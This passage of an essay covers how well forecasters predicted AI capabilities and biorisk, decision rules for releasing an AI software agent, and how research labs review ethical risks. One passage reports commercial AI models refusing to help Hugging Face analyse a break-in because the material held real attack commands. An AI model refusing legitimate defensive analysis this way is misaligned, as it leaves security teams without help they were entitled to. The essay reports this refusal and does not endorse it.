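| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
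| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming result rests on only 15 problems, so it is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five.

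Steady progress can also be hard to see in percentages. Todd writes that he hadn't fully appreciated how a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. On a test where this holds, a model that scores 4 per cent is only four doublings away from 64.

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list (seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize) until about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, which he had found with Anthropic's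 AI, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

LEAP's forecast technically did well, with a squared error of only 0.16, because the panel thought the event more likely than not and it happened. But a single probability for 2040 doesn't show how surprised the panel would have been to see it happen by 2026. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance by December 2027, for a squared error of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. A team that asks for probabilities at several dates will find out much sooner that its forecasters expect progress to be too slow.

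The third row of the table uses METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability stood at 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This single model accounted for most of the growth that the panel expected for the rest of the year. The median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030.

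METR then began to run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quotes an outside estimate for 1 September, extrapolated from an index of other tests, that puts the 80 per cent horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours. Naam quotes it to argue that such figures mislead, but if it is roughly right, LEAP's experts were too low by a factor of about eight with four months still to go.

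Some forecasts overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found reasonable arguments that much larger training runs might enable AI to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress that year was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before, but the jump in capability didn't happen. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, have since raised their estimate of actual progress to about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

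Bold public claims have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five whose outcomes were known by August 2026 and counts four as misses. The misses include the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its results don't show how accurate company leaders usually are, but they do make Todd's verdict on them look generous. Prominent sceptics have been wrong too. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls that the critic Ed Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025.

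Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point, and he finds none.

### Two studies of biological risk

Two studies on AI and biology show a gap between what AI can do and the effect it has. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the first, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach that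 level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The second study tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models with some of their usual safety filters removed. While the trial's results were still secret, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete three core tasks.

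| Expected share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| The researchers' own planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish. At the forecast rate of 27 per cent, about 21 of the 77 people in the group with AI would have finished, but only four did. In the other group, five of 76 finished.

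The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether AI helped. With so few successes, the data are consistent with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The forecasters had expected the rate to rise from 12 to 27 per cent, a factor of 2.25, which is within that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did tend to get further through the steps of each task. An analysis that the researchers designed afterwards, which pools all the tasks, suggests that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. The virologists, whose forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, had expected a similar ratio (40 to 30, or 1.33), though dividing medians gives only a rough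 figure.

Tests taken at a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. Participants in the laboratory trial could even use o3, the model that had matched the virologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that written advice is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

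Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning the first result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 one. Those estimates may prove too low, given how the capability forecasts turned out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. So far, one capability has arrived about five years early, and its measured effect in a single trial, with models now more than a year old, was smaller than expected.

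The two surveys also give some reason to doubt conditional forecasts. The first group's answers implied that the risk would reach 1.5 per cent once a model passed the virology test. The second group, surveyed after o3 had passed it, gave a median of 0.3 per cent for a similar outbreak in 2028, and 0.2 per cent once they knew the trial's result. The panels and definitions differed, and new safeguards may have reassured some people. But forecasters may also react less to an event than they had expected to.

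### Why forecasts miss

Capabilities sometimes improve abruptly. On 14 January 2026, the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, expected that task length to reach 24 hours by December, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous leader. She then guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster who draws a smooth curve through past models will miss a jump like this, even if the curve is right over several years.

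Some of the abruptness comes from the measurement. METR's set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, so the estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, is much harder.

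Tests are often a poor substitute for the work people care about. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics replied that the index behind the extrapolation may be unsuitable and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Errors in METR's timing of human workers can't account for much of the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a large systematic timing error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 and hardly affect how fast they double.

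A better explanation is that test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models on similar tasks. METR's November update added work that requires judgement. Models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

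A real capability can still run into practical bottlenecks, because speeding up one step doesn't speed up the others. In the laboratory trial, people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the other group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Benefits face bottlenecks too. New antibiotics, for example, still have to go through clinical trials, so a forecast based only on a model's ability to propose them will be too optimistic about the benefits to patients.

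Society also adapts. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of models have limited power to predict risk because the harm also depends on how exposed a society is, how well it copes with a shock, and what it does to prepare for the next one. For cyberattacks, they suggest measuring, among other things, how quickly organisations install software fixes. The first biological study illustrates how much preparation could matter. In a scenario where AI gives half of all non-experts a dangerous ability, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies prevented people from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Such adaptation is itself hard to forecast. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their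 method on Australia, they had no agreed standard for deciding whether the country was resilient enough.

Forecasts based on model releases can easily overlook the new ways users combine existing systems, because these require no new model. Cotra describes people organising AI agents into teams, in which a manager agent divides up a project and others carry out the parts. If agents can reliably do two weeks' work, a team might make progress on a project of almost any length, so a forecast of what one agent can do would miss much of what its users achieve. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

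A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would become obsolete and advised that training them should stop. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists and a stronger reason to rely on AI, and his prediction would have looked more accurate. A warning, by contrast, can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose that a risk estimate of 1.25 per cent persuades governments to require DNA screening, and the risk drops to 0.4 per cent. People may later dismiss the warning as exaggerated, although it correctly estimated the risk if nobody acted. A team can avoid this confusion by recording two forecasts, one that assumes no response and one that includes the response it expects.

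Finally, forecasters have few comparable cases to learn from. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days but were doubling about every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 42. With data from only a handful of new models, nobody could be sure which rate would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

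The pace may have changed again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also found that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But if the finding is right, older trends are a worse guide than they used to be, because they come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

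### From near questions to distant ones

The tournament data give little reason to trust the people who best predicted the last three years to predict the next thirty. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views of long-term risk.

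The institute could compare short-term accuracy only with long-term beliefs, because nobody can yet measure long-term accuracy. Good short-term forecasters may still turn out to be better judges of 2100, but they disagree with each other about it, so identifying them doesn't settle the argument. The most and least accurate groups also differed in skill by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any correlation would have been hard to detect.

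The biological survey had a similar result. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. These 15 people's median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group. That difference is small, given that individual answers ranged from below 0.005 to above 1 per cent.

Across these records, accuracy seems to depend heavily on the kind of question. Experts came closer than superforecasters on AI test scores in the 2022 tournament, while superforecasters came closer on green technology and on the laboratory trial. This may be because superforecasters usually expect less change than experts do, which is a simpler explanation than special insight into hydrogen and laboratory work. Expecting less change makes forecasts more accurate when practical obstacles slow progress and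 less accurate when a capability improves quickly. If so, a good overall record partly reflects which questions the organisers asked.

For the team with the software agent, this means separately scoring forecasts of what the agent can do, what people manage to do with it, and how much harm or good follows. Someone who correctly predicted that the agent would match human specialists by the spring has earned some trust in their forecasts of what next year's version can do, but that success is weak evidence that they can predict how many hospitals attackers will reach.

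*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments and acknowledges that short-term scores alone cannot resolve long-term debates. The tournaments would keep the scoring and also experiment with other ways of comparing arguments about the far future. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts a 9 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The answers will show whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, though eight years is only about a tenth of the time from 2022 to 2100.

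## Weighing distant benefits against distant harms

To make a decision from a list of effects with rough probabilities, a research team has to judge how good or bad each effect would be and whose gains and losses count. Those are moral choices, and simple arithmetic can show how much the decision depends on them.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose the team with the software agent can release it to everyone, release it in stages or withhold it. The team values the benefits of full release (safer programs, fewer cancelled operations, less fraud) at 100 units and a major attack at a loss of 2,000. A staged release keeps 80 units of the benefit, because some people have to wait, and halves the probability of an attack. Withholding counts as zero. If p is the probability of an attack after full release, these invented values give:

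- Full release: 100 − 2,000p
- Staged release: 80 − 1,000p
- Withholding: 0

Full release is better than staged release when 100 − 2,000p is greater than 80 − 1,000p, which means p is below 2 per cent. Staged release is better than withholding when 1,000p is less than 80, which means p is below 8 per cent. Above 8 per cent, withholding is best.

| Probability of an attack | Full release | Staged release | Withholding | Best option |
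|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 94 | 77 | 0 | Full release |
| 6% | −20 | 20 | 0 | Staged release |
| 36% | −620 | −280 | 0 | Withholding |

The three rows use the low end, middle and high end of the team's earlier estimate. That estimate didn't assume any particular kind of release, so a careful team would make a new one for each option. Since the range covers all three answers, the calculation isn't enough to decide between them, but it does show where better information would help. The best option changes if the probability is 10 per cent rather than 6, but not if it is 20 rather than 36.

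The team's two earlier averages also fall on opposite sides of the cut-off between staged release and withholding. The average of 7.5 per cent for unrelated errors narrowly favours staged release, while the average of 14 per cent for errors that all go the same way favours withholding. The decision can therefore depend on how the errors are related, a statistical detail that few people would notice in a report.

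Staged release does well here because it removes half the risk while giving up a fifth of the benefit. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, it would not be the best option at any probability.

### Moral choices inside the numbers

The figure of 2,000 depends on several moral judgements. The team defined a major attack as one that causes 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it has to decide how to compare deaths with money. Many people also think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. If the team agrees and counts the attack as twice as bad, both cut-offs halve, to 1 and 4 per cent. Withholding the agent is then the best option at the middle estimate of 6 per cent.

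The zero for withholding is only the baseline from which the team measures the other options. Harm will continue even if the team releases nothing, because hospitals will go on running flawed equipment and criminals will go on attacking it. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the same point about AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and such an AI might prevent many of those deaths. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who is also at risk without it.

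### Expected value

The calculation above follows the rule of maximising expected value, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a 10 per cent chance of saving a million people is better than saving one person for certain, even though the gamble will probably fail. Over many similar decisions, a team with the same information can't expect to do better on average by following another rule.

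That argument is weaker for a decision a team makes only once, or for a loss so large that it prevents any later decisions. Most people also dislike large gambles with their own lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even if winning also paid $10,000. A defender of expected value can account for this by giving later years of life less weight than earlier ones, as Bostrom does in some of his models.

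The objection that nobody knows the probabilities is harder to answer. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people often treat a probability as known because an expert supplied it, although experts have been wrong before and a rational person should allow for that. The team can average over several possible probabilities, but then it has to guess how much weight to give each one.

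### Precaution and its mirror image

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies a version of the precautionary principle to artificial general intelligence. In this version, people who face a threat of serious or irreversible harm should not put off precautions just because the science is uncertain. The paper treats this as a rule about the burden of proof rather than a ban, so developers have to show that the risks are manageable, and critics don't have to show that they aren't.

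One argument for this, which resembles the Collingridge dilemma, is that proof of a hazard often came too late to prevent severe damage, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts. A second argument concerns risks the team has not identified. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a choice between a well-understood option and one whose consequences depend largely on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an assessor who counts only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the second option. Research produces pleasant surprises too, so a team that relies on this argument should check whether surprises in its own field have mostly been pleasant or unpleasant.

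The best-known difficulty is that precaution can count against every option, including doing nothing. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) examines arguments of the form "this technology can lead to a disaster, so we should not develop it", which he calls mere possibility arguments. He warns that people can construct an unlimited number of them, since almost any action could start a chain of events that ends in war, and he proposes two tests for them.

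The first test is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. The software agent could lead to an attack that closes hospitals, but it could also find the flaw that would have allowed one. If nobody can say more than that, the two possibilities cancel out. The second test is to ask whether the harm would be just as plausible without the technology. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a divide between people who had it and people who didn't, but the same is true of sanitation, medicine and nearly every other useful technology, so the divide is no particular reason to stop nanotechnology.

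Hansson takes some mere possibilities seriously. If someone in an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and points it at their own head for fun, they should listen to a warning that it might be loaded, even with no evidence that it is, because nothing of value depends on pulling the trigger. But a great deal may depend on going ahead with a possible medicine or a tool for repairing hospital software.

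Some possibilities survive both tests. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) proposes taking these more seriously if they are novel, have no limits in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. He also recommends asking which decision the team could still defend afterwards, however things turn out. By these criteria, publishing the agent's weights deserves more caution than offering the agent on the company's own servers, because nobody could recall the copies.

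*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that if a rule against increasing catastrophic risk has no exceptions, even a tiny increase in the risk could outweigh any benefit. The paper also offers a proof that rules exempting small enough increases or risks violate other conditions that a good rule should meet. This counts against precaution as a complete method for ranking policies, but a team can still demand stronger evidence before taking a step it can't reverse.

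### Keeping options open

When the team can't reverse a step, it may be worth giving up some of the benefit to learn more first. Suppose that 0.3, 6 and 36 per cent are equally likely to be the true probability of an attack. If the team has to choose now, its best option is to withhold the agent, which is worth zero. If it could find out the true probability before choosing, it would release the agent fully at 0.3 per cent (worth 94), release it in stages at 6 per cent (worth 20) and withhold it at 36 per cent (worth zero). The average of these values is 38, so the team should be willing to give up as much as 38 units, more than a third of the whole benefit, to find out. A real test would be worth less because it would reveal less.

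Bostrom models a similar problem, in which a developer keeps testing a finished but unreleased system. The chance of catastrophe starts at one of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and the developer has no idea which. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but the developer still does better by letting the results determine the launch date than by fixing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

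Waiting can cause harm that no later decision can undo. If criminals close a hospital in March using a flaw that the agent would have found in January, releasing the agent in April won't help those patients. A careful laboratory could also spend six months studying the risk, only for a careless competitor to release a similar agent first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies a race to build artificial general intelligence, cites an earlier argument that intense competition forces companies and countries to lower their safety standards.

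### Whether someone else would do it anyway

The effect of releasing an AI agent depends on what would have happened without the release. If a rival will publish a similar agent in six months, withholding this one mostly postpones both its benefits and the attacks it would enable.

This doesn't change which option is best, though people often treat it as a reason to go ahead. Suppose three-quarters of the benefits and three-quarters of the harm would come about anyway. The team's own release then adds a benefit of 25 and a possible harm of 500, or a benefit of 20 at half the risk if it releases in stages. The benefits and the harm have shrunk by the same proportion, so the cut-offs are still 2 and 8 per cent, although the decision matters less.

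The "someone else will" argument favours release only if it discounts more of the harm than of the benefit. It is self-serving when a company applies it only to the harm, reasoning that criminals would have obtained such an agent anyway while taking full credit for every hospital the agent protects. Hansson's second test also counts against such claims. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else, so the hope was no reason to fund nanotechnology in particular.

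Withholding a model can affect attackers and defenders differently. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A government agency or a criminal organisation may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software cannot. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. After one year the attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having found one, and the defenders 50 per cent, so an immediate release adds more to what defenders can do than to what these attackers can do. But it also gives almost the full ability to petty criminals, who would otherwise have had nothing comparable.

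Commey chose these rates for illustration, and each of the four release policies in the model comes out best under some assumptions. There is a little real evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with a model it ran on its own computers.

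A team that expects somebody else to do the work should say who, by when and with what safeguards. For hacking ability in general, the timing can now be roughly estimated. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that Commey cites show that the leading models with published weights perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Even the shorter gap may give hospitals enough time to install important security fixes.

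Commey also shows that commercial interests can distort this judgement in either direction. A company that sells access to its model earns money from restricting it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Giving a model away may win a company customers for its other products or undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by the misuse. And if each laboratory justifies its choices by pointing to the others, they are all partly responsible for the race they cite as a fact.

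### Who gains and who bears the risk

A total can hide that some people get the benefits and others bear the risk. Companies that can pay for the software agent will gain first. An attack would hurt patients in hospitals with old equipment, who had no say in the release and may never hear of the agent. One response is to give more weight to losses among people who are badly off or can't protect themselves. This lowers the cut-offs, as doubling the harm did.

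Another option is to change who bears the risk. Suppose the company spends 10 units of the benefit on helping hospitals install repairs, and this halves the damage an attack would do. Staged release is then worth 70 − 500p. When p is 6 per cent, its value doubles from 20 to 40, and it stays better than withholding until p reaches 14 per cent. Here the fairer plan also has the higher total, though that won't always happen.

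The people who decide whether to take a risk may gain more from it than others do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily look like a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Bostrom calculates how risky launching a superintelligence could be and still raise average life expectancy. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent. These are break-even points for life expectancy alone and do not show whether people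 would consent to the risk. They also leave out disagreement about timing, since Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist in reaching the 97 per cent figure, and leaves the view that future generations also count for later work. In 2003 he had shown that if all possible future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile because it lowers the risk of extinction. He therefore reached nearly opposite conclusions depending on who counts. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position he sees in Bostrom's 2026 paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

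Nearly every large decision changes who will be born. If only harm to particular existing people counts, a company that leaves behind a danger for the year 2150 wrongs nobody. That is hard to believe, although people who leave out the unborn can argue that someone who never exists loses nothing. Economists often apply a discount rate that counts future people for less. At 3 per cent a year, a death in a hundred years counts for about a twentieth of a death today. In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later "ethically indefensible". A discount for the chance that the harm will never happen is easier to defend, but that chance should already be included in the estimate of the harm's probability.

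These questions hardly matter for the software agent, because almost everyone affected within the team's two-year period is already alive, but they may matter more than anything else for research on systems that could transform society. A team can run the calculation with and without counting future generations and report whether the best option changes, keeping in mind that those generations may judge the outcome by different moral standards.

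### Cluelessness

A team that tries to weigh remote effects can't foresee most of them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned this problem into an argument against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out its steps. Many actions affect which people are born, and those people's actions affect who is born later, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the total. If rightness depends on all the consequences, we can hardly ever know whether we acted rightly, and we can't even know that Hitler acted wrongly. Since we obviously do know that, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

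In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepts that remote effects are large. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other travellers by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child is conceived. That child's whole life then follows from the small act. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to balance. If a million independent effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average.

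Greaves replies that such effects do cancel out in expected value, even though they don't in reality. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We have no reason to favour either, so we should consider them equally likely, and they make no difference to the choice.

This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which can produce contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the chance that it is red could be one half (red or not red) or one in ten (if there are ten colours). Greaves thinks a restricted version of the principle must still be right, as it is for a coin we know nothing about, though nobody has formulated it exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between these simple cases and harder ones, and argues that the problem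 is worse than she believes.

In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex, there are definite reasons to expect one option to have better remote effects, definite reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so being unable to weigh them is no reason to treat a good and a bad effect as equally likely. Similarly, the software agent could make the systems that society depends on more reliable for decades, or its success could attract money to more powerful agents that nobody can control.

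A range of probabilities can represent this kind of ignorance. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented values. Donating to a malaria charity brings a benefit of 10 now, and granting wishes to sick children brings 1. The remote effect is −100 if the world's resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 30 per cent after the wishes, but somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent after the malaria donation. The expected total is then 6 for the wishes and between −60 and 15 for the malaria donation, so neither is clearly better.

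Under a permissive rule that Greaves considers, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. If the software team applied this rule to its range of 0.3 to 36 per cent, all three options would be acceptable, so the rule would not help it choose. Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that such a rule is plausible and that it conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can.

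Dorsey (2012) replies in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world. The MIT notes add that a human life is no less valuable when other lives may also be at stake. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that we can know which patterns of action tend to turn out better, even if we can't trace the results of a single act. This helps with familiar actions, such as repairing flaws promptly, but much less with releasing a new kind of system.

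Kollin and colleagues suggest setting aside the people for whom we have no idea which option is better, and deciding by the effects on everyone else. In their example, only the immediate effects remain, and the malaria donation comes out ahead by 10 to 1. The main objection is that such rankings can be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone who follows them might pay for a series of exchanges and end up where they started. Kollin and colleagues propose a way to plan a series of choices that avoids this. Companies would also be tempted to misuse the method, because a laboratory could claim to be clueless about any distant danger it would prefer to ignore.

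Whether we can compare actions by their long-run effects is still disputed. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition for critiques of a recent argument by Anthony DiGiovanni. The forum's *CFP* summarises the argument as the claim that our evidence about long-run effects is too coarse to compare actions. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the forum received 76 essays, but the judges did not award the top prize of up to $50,000. The judges, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen, were a demanding audience because all three had published arguments for taking cluelessness seriously.

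Greaves herself wonders how much the problem should worry us in practice. Choosing a job, having a child and raising taxes to pay for schools also involve good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary and make them anyway.

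## Turning foresight into research and release decisions

An assessment affects a project only if it reaches someone who has the power to change the project and is required to respond. Before the work begins, a laboratory should therefore decide who receives the assessment, what they may alter, delay or stop, and what happens if the assessors and the project leader disagree. The rule for disagreements matters most, because nobody needs special authority to act on advice that everyone accepts.

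Without such rules, ethicists tend to be in a weak position. Palmås and colleagues observe that project leaders often expect them to manage ethical implications or make the work look more legitimate, rather than help set its priorities. Engineers also hope for a clear recommendation, while ethicists often stress how contestable the values are. Palmås and colleagues find a better precedent in clinical genetics and organ transplantation, where early bioethical frameworks reshaped research priorities as well as regulation. Medicine has an advantage because an ethics committee can usually refuse permission for a study on patients. Most AI experiments have no human subjects, so no such committee reviews them.

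Google had a bitter disagreement of this kind in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, while she says the company fired her. The paper still appeared in 2021, and Google had lost one of the people best placed to advise it.

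A better procedure would have both sides write down their reasons and give the decision to someone senior to both, with a deadline. By default, the disputed step should stop until that person decides, because otherwise the project's leader could win by waiting.

Companies, universities and governments have tried several arrangements for assessing the possible effects of research. The best evidence that any of them changed the research would be a plan that was revised after the assessment, with some reason to think the assessment caused the revision.

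### Review bodies at Google DeepMind

In 2022, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and experts in safety, security and policy. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the committee regularly suggested changing or slowing research, and identified projects that needed outside advice. Such a committee can act early because it sees projects as well as finished products. But they describe only a power to suggest, and they don't say who decided if a team refused or name any project that the committee slowed. Outside experts, rather than the committee, seem to have prompted the one documented change to AlphaFold's release.

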